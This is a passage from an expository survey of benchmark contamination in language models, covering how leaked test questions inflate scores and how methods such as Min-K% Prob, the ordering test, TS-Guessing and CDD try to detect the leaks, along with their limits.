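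Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ. The change a leaked question made to the parameters shrinks by the same factor, and falls below a fraction ε of its original size within ln(1/ε) / (λγ) steps, where γ is now the average learning rate. For example, if λ is 0.1 and γ is 0.0001, the change falls below 5% of its original size within about 300,000 steps.

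In their experiments, models forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate what larger models had forgotten. They concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate is rough because early training also influences everything the model learns later, and because they ran no experiments on models larger than OLMo-7B. The model may also still remember the other 90% of the data.

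Other studies support the general pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting result. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added the same test questions and other passages to training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that models with up to 8 billion parameters memorised less from the larger set. *The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper by some of the researchers behind the MATH experiment, concludes that memorisation depends on the model's size and the test's share of the training data.

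But a model can appear to have forgotten a test when it hasn't. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters for 25 billion tokens. They added five copies of the GSM-8K and MBPP test questions to the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. They then trained both sets of models on the benchmarks' official practice questions, which included no test questions, and the contaminated models scored higher again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

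These gaps are small, and the researchers didn't repeat the training runs to check how much the results vary by chance, but nearly all the gaps are in the same direction. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so some of the gain was real improvement.

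Schaeffer and colleagues saw the opposite effect in models that had memorised more. When pretraining included more than 10 copies of MATH, fine-tuning on the official training problems made models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because it overwrote what they had memorised.

A leak in post-training can have a large effect because post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The copies made up about 27% of the contaminated set. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so you can't tell from a high score alone whether a model trained on leaked benchmarks or on more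 clean data.

### Old questions compared with new ones

Experiments with deliberate contamination measure the effect of a known amount, but they don't show how much contamination has raised the scores of the models people use. One way to find out is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM-8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models.

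Comparing scores on GSM-8K and the new test is only fair if the two are equally hard. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM-8K problems and 4.36 of the new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Two language models whose training data predates GSM-8K also did about equally well on both tests.

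Some newer models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Even models with a clear gap could solve many new problems. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models could have been contaminated despite their small gaps. If a model can already solve nearly all the problems, a and b are almost equal and a leak makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data.

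A gap doesn't prove contamination either. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM-8K, a possible sign of having trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only moderate. One model with a large gap showed little sign of having memorised the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM-8K examples in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

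Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether contamination changes how models rank. They analysed existing results for 47 public models on GSM-8K, MMLU and two other benchmarks, ranking the models once by their answers to the original questions and once by their answers to paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

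To check that their method could detect a leak, they also analysed models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised these models' scores on the originals by an average of 18.7 points relative to the paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty. One model fell 17 places on GSM-8K when paraphrases replaced the original questions. In a simulation, the ranking changed little until a leak gave half of the models an advantage of about 16 points on half of the questions.

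This result is good evidence about rankings, but weaker evidence that contamination raised every model's score by a similar amount. Paraphrasing one benchmark, HellaSwag, lowered scores by about 21 points even for models assumed to be clean. If every model had memorised some of the original questions, the resulting drop would be hard to distinguish from this one. The 47 models are also open models from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not apply to today's leading models.

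Developers can measure accidental contamination more directly, because they can train the same model with and without the leaked text. *Olmo 3* reports this comparison for a late stage of pretraining, with 100 billion tokens in each run. Removing the leaks substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. However, the run without the leaks also lacked the benchmarks' official training questions, including over 60,000 examples for DROP, and their absence may explain part of the difference. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way.

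### What can be inferred about frontier models

Most leading labs don't disclose how many copies of a test their models trained on, or at what stage. But their training sets are so large that a single stray copy is unlikely to matter much. Bordt and colleagues cite 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 70B. One copy of the MATH test set would be about one ten-millionth of that. In the MATH experiment, the largest model's score jumped when the test set made up 2% of the training data, a share that would require more than 200,000 copies in Llama's training set.

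A large model probably needs far fewer copies of a benchmark question to raise its score, though. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to that of the largest, which had only 1.6 billion parameters. Larger training sets also tend to contain more copies. In a sample of 100 billion tokens of web text, they found that benchmark questions with close matches usually had fewer than 10. At a similar rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens could contain hundreds of copies of some questions unless the developer removed duplicates. Those copies would also be spread throughout training, and models in the experiments remembered questions best when the copies were spread out this way.

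The effects of some leaks last through a full training run, since leading models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Developers' own estimates of how much contamination raises scores vary widely. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results, while Meta estimated that it might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's PiQA score and up to 14 to its HellaSwag score. Both companies looked for matching text, so they could have missed reworded copies.

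Contamination can add at most 10 points to the score of a model that would get 90% on a clean test, but a much smaller gain can decide which of two leading models ranks first. If both would score 90% on clean questions, but one has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, that model will score 92%.

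## How can contamination be detected without the training data?

Word matching requires the training data, which most leading labs keep private. Outside investigators therefore have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior, and the methods they can use depend on their access to the model. They can see the probability of each token the model processes for some models, but only the text output for many others, and sometimes they have only a set of benchmark scores.

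Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Most methods give each text a score, and the investigator picks a threshold beyond which a text counts as training data. Researchers often grade a method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

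### Text the model predicts too well

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so one sign of contamination is that a model predicts a benchmark question unusually well. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 15 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 15 equally likely tokens each time.

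Low perplexity may just mean that a text is easy to predict. It also averages over every token, including words such as "the" that any model can guess. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. Their method, Min-K% Prob, rests on the assumption that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

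Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those tokens only

where E is the number of tokens in that group. Shi and colleagues set k to 20 after trying five values.

The table uses the sentence "The ferry carried 108 cars across the bay on Tuesday" as an example and treats each word as one token. It shows invented probabilities for one model that has never seen the sentence and another that trained on it.

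| Token | Probability, unseen | Probability, trained on |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | **0.12** |
| ferry | **0.01** | **0.05** |
| carried | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 108 | **0.001** | 0.20 |
| cars | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| across | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| bay | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| on | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With ten tokens and k = 20, only the two least likely tokens count (in bold). For the first model, these are "108" and "ferry", and the score is (ln 0.001 + ln 0.01)/2 = (−6.91 − 4.61)/2 = −5.76. For the second model, they are "ferry" and "The", and the score is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.12)/2 = −2.56. The average over all ten tokens changes much less, from −2.73 to −1.20, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 15.3 to 3.3.

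A score of −2.56 means little without a threshold, and setting one requires texts already known to be in or out of the training data. To look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, Shi and colleagues set the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 first published in 2023, too late to be included. Checking a benchmark would require similar examples for the model being tested.

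They also tested the method on planted benchmark questions. They mixed 200 examples from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of ordinary text, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture once, and compared its scores on those examples with its scores on 200 others from each benchmark. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.86, barely better than perplexity's 0.84. Its performance also depended heavily on how strongly the model had learned from each example. With a learning rate ten times lower, its AUC on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

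A high Min-K% score means that even the hardest words in a text were fairly easy for the model to predict. The model may have been trained on the text, or the text may have no hard words. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made up of common words.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, tried to correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives. The score for a token is

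(log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens the model could have chosen, weighted by their probabilities. The text's score is again the average of the lowest k%. The assumption is that training tends to make the actual next token a peak in the model's distribution, even if its probability is low.

Suppose a model gives the next word in a text a probability of 0.2. If nine other words share the remaining 0.8 equally, the next word is the model's first choice, and Min-K%++ gives it a score of +2. If one other word has all of the 0.8, the score is −2. Min-K% Prob would treat the two cases identically. On a set of old and new Wikipedia articles, Min-K%++ raised the average AUC by 6 to 10 points over Min-K% Prob, depending on the setting. However, it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which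 closed models generally don't provide.

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a related correction in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. They take each token's loss, −log p, and subtract λ times the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. A correct prediction is then stronger evidence that the text was in the training data if the model had many plausible alternatives. With λ = 1, this is the numerator of the Min-K%++ formula with its sign reversed. The method also differs from Min-K%++ in averaging over the first occurrence of each token in the text. They report that average AUC improved by at most 3.5%, so predictable text remains a problem.

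### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the problem of predictable text by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in other orders. The published order is often arbitrary, but a model that trained on the benchmark file may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign that order a higher probability.

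The basic test has three steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Count how many shuffled versions have a higher total than the published one, and calculate p = (count + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, which occurs when the published order scores higher than every shuffle. If three shuffles score higher than the published order, p is 4/100 = 0.04. If 50 do, p is 0.51, and there is no sign of contamination.

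If the model never trained on the benchmark and the order of the questions is arbitrary, the published order is as likely to rank first as any of the 99 shuffles. It has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first and a 5 in 100 chance of ranking in the top five. An investigator who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly accuse a clean model at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model and any questions, however capable or predictable, because every version contains the same questions.

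Min-K% Prob has no such guarantee. An investigator who gets a score of −2.56 doesn't know what the model would have scored on that text without having trained on it. Scores on other texts can suggest a threshold, but those texts may be easier or harder to predict. In the ordering test, the shuffles show directly what to expect from a clean model.

The basic test is slow because very small p-values require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also use a faster version. They divide the benchmark into groups of consecutive questions and shuffle the questions within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero. This version controls false positives only approximately, but it can produce very small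 p-values from about 50 shuffles per group.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each with between 500 and about 1,500 questions. The faster version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test began to detect contamination at around four copies.

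They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the ARC-Easy science questions. That would be strong evidence from a single test, but it is borderline after accounting for the roughly 30 they ran.

The test's guarantee holds only if the questions are in arbitrary order. If a file sorts its questions by topic or puts near-duplicates together, even an uncontaminated model may assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. MMLU has a separate file for each subject, and Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 had this problem. They excluded the files that the test flagged for models that could not have seen MMLU, so the remaining results are only suggestive. Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by shuffling the questions before publication.

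A positive result from a properly shuffled benchmark is strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark file or a copy in the same order. It doesn't show which questions the model memorized or how much the contamination raised its score. A negative result is weaker evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because the test can miss scattered questions, reworded copies and files reshuffled before training.

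### Recited questions and hidden options

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so none of these methods work on them. An investigator can still ask such a model to recite the benchmark. Oren and colleagues describe a method by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu in which the investigator gives the model the start of a test question, asks for the rest, and has GPT-4 judge how closely the result matches the original. With the ferry question from earlier, the investigator could supply "A ferry holds 18 cars and makes 7 crossings a day. On Tuesday two" and see whether the model continues with "crossings ran half full and the rest ran full".

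This assumes that a contaminated model remembers the text well enough to reproduce it. A close match is convincing if the details are arbitrary, since a model could hardly guess that two crossings ran half full. Even so, the model may have learned such details from the question's source rather than from the benchmark. Failure to reproduce the text is weak evidence against contamination, because models can benefit from questions that they can't recite, and developers may train models not to repeat documents.

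Investigators can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in, a method called Testset Slot Guessing, or TS-Guessing. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, gave models the question, the correct answer and the other wrong options. They removed questions with yes-or-no options, mathematical options or two very similar options, since a model could work out the hidden option without having seen it. They then measured the share of hidden options that the model reproduced exactly.

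ChatGPT reproduced 52% on MMLU and GPT-4 reproduced 57%, but neither model exceeded 12% on any of five other benchmarks. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, its rate rose to nearly 100%, so the method can detect heavy contamination.

The method assumes that a model has no other way to guess the hidden option, which is doubtful for some questions. One MMLU question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. ChatGPT supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". The exact match is suspicious, but drug traffickers are also an obvious example of such an actor.

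A low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to follow the instructions. Llama 2 13B reproduced no MMLU options and Mistral-7B only 1%, but Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer instead of the missing wrong one.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a more recent study of six models and 513 MMLU questions, uses a looser standard. It counts a question as contaminated if the model's guess shares at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model correctly restores a single word removed from the question. It puts the chance of guessing that word without prior exposure at about 0.002%, which would be right for a word picked at random from the vocabulary but is far too low for a gap in a sentence. In the ferry question, this method would remove the longest word, "crossings",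 which most readers could supply.

Comparing a model's results on old and new questions gives a better idea of how often an uncontaminated model would guess correctly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 restored missing column names in databases. It got 33% right on Spider, an older benchmark, and 13% on a recent one.

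*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies TS-Guessing to newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed hidden options much less often on these than on existing benchmarks. Contamination of the older benchmarks would produce this difference, but the new questions may also have less obvious wrong options.

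### Answers that hardly vary

A model that has memorised an answer may give it in nearly the same words every time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, built a method on this idea, called CDD (contamination detection via output distribution). The investigator first gets the model's answer at temperature 0, with no random variation. The next step is to collect n more answers at a higher temperature and count how many are nearly the same:

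Peak = (1/n) × the number of answers with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ αl

Here s₀ is the temperature-0 answer, sᵢ is one of the others, and ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. The variable l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.05, so two long answers count as nearly the same if they differ by at most five edits. They call a question leaked if more than 1% of the answers pass this test.

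That is a low threshold, since one near-copy among 50 answers (2%) is enough for a positive result. The justification is that long answers rarely match by chance. Even if each token had a 95% chance of being repeated, two answers would share a run of 100 tokens only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

The assumption is weaker for short or formulaic answers. Any model that can solve the ferry question might answer "108" every time, so it would look contaminated if the investigator asked only for the answer. A positive result shows that the model's answers are unusually uniform, which could be because the model memorised the answer or because the question allows only one sensible answer.

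Dong and colleagues tested CDD on models they had fine-tuned on HumanEval or GSM-8K, including versions with reworded questions and different solutions. CDD had an AUC of 0.76 for the programming problems and 0.85 for the maths problems, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 for Min-K% Prob. Fine-tuning on a small dataset usually leaves stronger traces than pretraining, so these results don't show that CDD would detect a few copies of a benchmark in a pretraining set.

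The threshold may not suit other models either. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports that small models' answers varied more, even when the models had memorised the material. The researchers gave CDD the best possible chance by choosing the threshold that best separated contaminated from clean examples. An investigator can't do that without already knowing which examples are contaminated.

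### When examples stop helping

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki et al., 2026) detects contamination by testing whether examples from a dataset help a model predict the rest of it. If the dataset is new to the model, the examples reveal its style and vocabulary, which should improve predictions. The examples add little if the model has already learned the dataset, and they may disrupt its memory of the exact text.

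For each document, the procedure is:

1. Find three similar documents in the same dataset and take 100 tokens from each.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the document where the preceding words also appear in those extracts.
3. At each position, have the model predict the next token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with the extracts placed before it.
4. Record +1 if the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if they turn a right one into a wrong one, and 0 if nothing changes.

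The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. For example, in a patent document that a small model had trained on, extracts improved 2 predictions and worsened 11, which gives a score of 11/13 = 0.85. In a patent document from 2025, they improved 10 and worsened 1, which gives 1/11 = 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change, so choosing carefully which positions to test saves many queries. An audit of 100 documents, with 16 positions per document and two predictions per position, takes at most 3,200 queries.

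Lau and colleagues tested the method on 19 versions of open models with known training data. For the 11 that had only been pretrained, it distinguished training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.73 for a recitation test and 0.60 for Min-K% Prob. With a threshold set on the other models, the method detected 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. It was less reliable for single documents, with an AUC of 0.78.

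Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the training data and differed from it in other ways. A simple classifier that used only the texts, not the language model, could partly tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.718). The training datasets were also broad collections, such as Wikipedia articles and code, rather than benchmarks.

To remove these differences, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen groups of datasets. The method's AUC dropped to 0.858, slightly below Min-K% Prob's 0.879. Simply counting correct predictions did better than both, at 0.935 for the same number of queries. Lau and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model directly on a few datasets makes it fit them closely, which favours these simpler measures. The ranking could therefore differ for contamination in pretraining.

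Another experiment is better evidence that the score tracks exposure to a benchmark. The team fine-tuned a small model on GSM-8K, on MBPP, on both, or on neither. The scores separated the two benchmarks almost perfectly when the model had trained on only one, and hardly at all when it had trained on both or neither.

The method worked poorly on five commercial models. It requires a model to continue a document, but without the extracts Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 replied as an assistant about 93% of the time, so their results are meaningless. For Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores on older datasets were mostly close to those on two datasets from 2026. All three models had lower scores on MMLU than on either of the new datasets.

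That doesn't show that MMLU is uncontaminated. A capable model may predict most of MMLU's text correctly without any extracts, which leaves few predictions to improve and makes the score unreliable. Lau and colleagues call the audit exploratory. Some providers have since removed the feature that lets users make a model continue a text.

### Scores that don't carry over

The last approach needs only scores. The comparison of GSM-8K with GSM1k described earlier was of this kind, and it worked because people had checked that the two tests were about equally hard. *ConStat* uses other models to correct for differences in difficulty instead:

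1. Score the suspect model on the benchmark and on a reference version, such as reworded questions or new questions of the same kind.
2. Score a group of other models on both tests.
3. Use the other models' results to fit a curve, H, that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the reference version.
4. Calculate the suspect model's excess, δ = S_benchmark − H(S_reference).
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions and models, to check whether the excess could be due to chance.

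For example, suppose models that score 60% on the reference version usually score about 65% on the benchmark, because the benchmark is slightly easier. A model that scores 60% on the reference version and 78% on the benchmark has an excess of 13 points.

Unlike the other methods, this one estimates how much a score is inflated. But it can't show that the test was in the training data, since tuning the model to the benchmark's format could produce the same excess. It also assumes that scores on the two tests are related in the same way for the suspect model as for the others. If the other models were also trained on the leaked questions, the curve will include the effect, and the suspect model will look normal. As with GSM1k, this method won't detect a leak if the model could have answered the questions anyway.

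The table summarises what each method requires and assumes.

| Method | Access needed | What it targets | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each token in the text | A single text | Text that is easy to predict was in the training data |
| Min-K% Prob | Probability of each token in the text | A single text | Unseen text contains some very unlikely tokens |
| Min-K%++ | Probability of every possible token | A single text | Training makes the actual token more likely than the alternatives |
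| Ordering test | Probability of each token in the text | A whole benchmark file | The published order is arbitrary |
| Completion | Text output | A single question | A contaminated model can recite the question |
| TS-Guessing | Text output | A multiple-choice question | A clean model can't guess the hidden option |
| CDD | Repeated text output at different temperatures | A single question | A clean model varies its wording |
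| *Uncovering the Tells* | Text output from a model that will continue a document | A whole dataset | Examples help less if the model has already seen the dataset |
| *ConStat* | Scores of several models on two tests | Inflation of a benchmark score | The two tests are related in the same way for all the models |

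## What do the surveys and tests of detection methods conclude?

Surveys of contamination detection mostly list the methods and their limits. Researchers who have tested the methods on models with known training data are more sceptical, because many of the methods did little better than guessing. An outside audit can sometimes give good evidence that a model has seen a benchmark, but it can't rule out contamination.

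### How the surveys classify the methods

Xu and colleagues define contamination and review ways to detect and prevent it. They divide detection methods into matching and comparison. Matching looks for overlap between the test and either the training data or the model's output, while comparison looks for suspicious differences, such as lower scores on newer questions. They conclude that developers can't fully remove the risk of contamination, because large models need huge amounts of text and other models now write some of it. They call human evaluation a potentially ideal alternative, though an expensive and subjective one.

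Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also reviewed the effects of contamination at different stages, the strengths and limits of detection methods, and possible remedies in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Model*. Several of them had also developed TS-Guessing. They called their paper the first survey in the field, although Xu and colleagues' came out at about the same time.

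Two other surveys sort the methods by what an investigator can see. Cheng and colleagues distinguish full access to the model, access to its token probabilities, and access to its text output alone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, by Ravaut and colleagues, divides the methods first by whether the training data is public, and then by the same three levels of access. It covers more than 50 techniques and is the most useful of these surveys for choosing among them.

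Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, instead grouped methods by what has to be true for them to work. The same method can therefore appear under quite different headings:

| Method | Xu and colleagues | Ravaut and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comparison of content | Model confidence | Seen text has a high probability |
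| Ordering test | Comparison of sequence | Model confidence | Seen text is more probable than a similar unseen text |
| TS-Guessing | Matching | Memorisation | The model can supply a key detail |
| CDD | Comparison of content | Model confidence | The model's output varies less |

Xu and colleagues use "membership inference" to mean prompting a model to produce test content, while Fu and colleagues use it for any attempt to detect whether a single text was in the training data. Ravaut and colleagues' summary of the model access each method requires appears to swap two entries. It lists the ordering test as needing only text output and CDD as needing token probabilities, but the reverse is true.

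The surveys agree on the main obstacles to detection. Comparing a test with the training data is the most direct method, but developers of commercial models rarely allow it. Developers can also evade detection. Xu et al. and Ravaut et al. both describe an experiment in which Jasper Dekoninck and others had GPT-4 paraphrase benchmark questions, then fine-tuned models on the paraphrases. Scores rose by up to 15%, and existing detectors did not detect the contamination.

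### Eight assumptions and how they fared

Fu and colleagues collected 81 papers on contamination and kept the 50 that proposed or evaluated a way to detect it. From these they extracted eight assumptions.

| Assumption | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seen text has a higher probability than unseen text | Perplexity, Min-K% Prob | Earlier studies and Fu and colleagues' own test |
| Seen text is much more probable than a similar unseen text | Replacing words with synonyms, ordering test | Earlier studies of small edits to the text |
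| Seen text is much more probable than it is for a model that hasn't seen it | Comparison with a second model | Earlier studies |
| The model can reproduce seen text | Completion | Fu and colleagues' own test |
| The model can supply a missing key detail | TS-Guessing | Not tested |
| The model's output varies less on seen text | CDD | Fu and colleagues' own test |
| The model can produce examples when given the dataset's name | Asking for items from a named test set | An earlier study |
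| The model does much better on a seen dataset than on an altered version | Changing the numbers in maths problems | Not tested |

Their own tests used four kinds of model with known training data. For each dataset, they sampled up to 1,000 texts that the model had trained on and up to 1,000 that had been held back, then calculated twelve measures for each text, including perplexity, Min-K% Prob and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

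None of the measures worked well on pretraining data. For Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, two open models, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, depending on the kind of text. Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. For one medical model, the average AUC was 0.52 on one dataset and 0.74 on another, where perplexity alone reached 0.99. Fu and colleagues suspect that, because pretraining datasets are so large, models learn general patterns from them and memorise few individual texts.

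Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight assumptions can often fail, but detectors that rely on those assumptions may still be useful. The two pretrained models were trained on only about one and a half to two passes through their data, so a benchmark with many copies on the web might leave clearer traces. Some of the tests were also indirect. For the assumption behind CDD, for example, they measured uncertainty about the next token rather than how much whole answers differed. They did not run the ordering test, which combines evidence from a whole benchmark, though they question whether coding and reasoning tests meet its requirement of an arbitrary order.

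### Detecting the date instead of the exposure

Many detectors had scored much higher in earlier studies, partly because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods. Researchers often used older Wikipedia articles as seen text and articles about events after the model's training as unseen text. A model tends to assign low probability to new names and events whether or not it trained on those older articles. A detector can therefore get a high AUC by distinguishing old text from new.

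Ravaut and colleagues describe three studies that exposed this problem. In one, Michael Duan and others tested detectors on Pythia models. AUCs were mostly below 0.6, but accuracy improved sharply when the unseen texts were newer than the training data. In another, Matthieu Meeus and others trained a simple classifier based only on which words each text contained, and it separated the seen and unseen texts well without using the language model.

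The third study, by Pratyush Maini and others, replaced the seen texts with held-back text from the same collection as Pythia's training data. The model had now trained on neither group, so a sound detector should have had an AUC of about 0.5, but the AUC was still 0.7.

Differences in subject and style cause the same problem. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Pythia-6.9B had an average perplexity of 7.9 on scientific papers it had trained on and 8.0 on papers it hadn't. For YouTube subtitles, the figures were 13.2 and 12.7. A perplexity detector would therefore appear accurate if the seen texts were papers and the unseen ones were subtitles. With the groups reversed, it would tend to flag the unseen papers and miss the seen subtitles.

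The solution is to divide one collection at random, train a model on one half and test the detector on both halves. This works for researchers who train their own models, but an outside investigator can't choose at random which questions a company's model has seen.

Comparing scores on tests from before and after a model's training cutoff has a similar weakness. Some studies found that GPT models did worse on newer programming problems, which contamination would explain, but newer problems may also be harder. According to Ravaut and colleagues, Jialun Cao and others found that models sometimes did better on code written after the cutoff.

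### Contamination hidden by later training

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* avoids the date problem by randomly splitting each of six maths and science benchmarks in half. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean examples and one half of each benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on clean questions, and ran ten detectors before and after this step.

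In a separate experiment, they took four models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them only on benchmark questions with written-out reasoning. An outsider wouldn't have the reasoning used in training, so the detectors examined eight new answers that the model generated for each question. The table shows the average AUC for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after reinforcement learning | Four reasoning models |
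|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (comparison with a reference model) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Max-K% Prob (the most likely tokens) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51–0.59 |

LiRA held up best, but it assumes the investigator has data like the model's training data. After a longer run of 156 reinforcement learning steps, the scores of detectors that use no reference model fell to about 0.5. The researchers note that developers often train for much longer.

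The contaminated Qwen model kept part of its advantage on the benchmarks after reinforcement learning. Before that training, it scored 8.8 points higher than a model fine-tuned only on clean data. The researchers report a remaining gain of 7.1 points afterwards, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning, the gain was 5.0 points. By then, most of the remaining evidence of contamination had also faded.

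The researchers trace this effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the model. The detectors rely on a gap in loss:

G = (average loss on unseen questions) − (average loss on seen questions)

where the averages cover the model's correct answers. Correct answers to unseen questions vary more in probability, so clipping removes more of the unusual ones from the update. Training then concentrates on typical correct answers, the loss on unseen questions falls faster, and G shrinks.

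The mathematical argument relies on strong simplifications, including that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions themselves. An experiment supports its conclusion better. The loss detector's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 with clipping, but only to 0.73 without it. Under a second training method, the AUC was 0.58 with clipping and 0.74 without. More supervised fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination.

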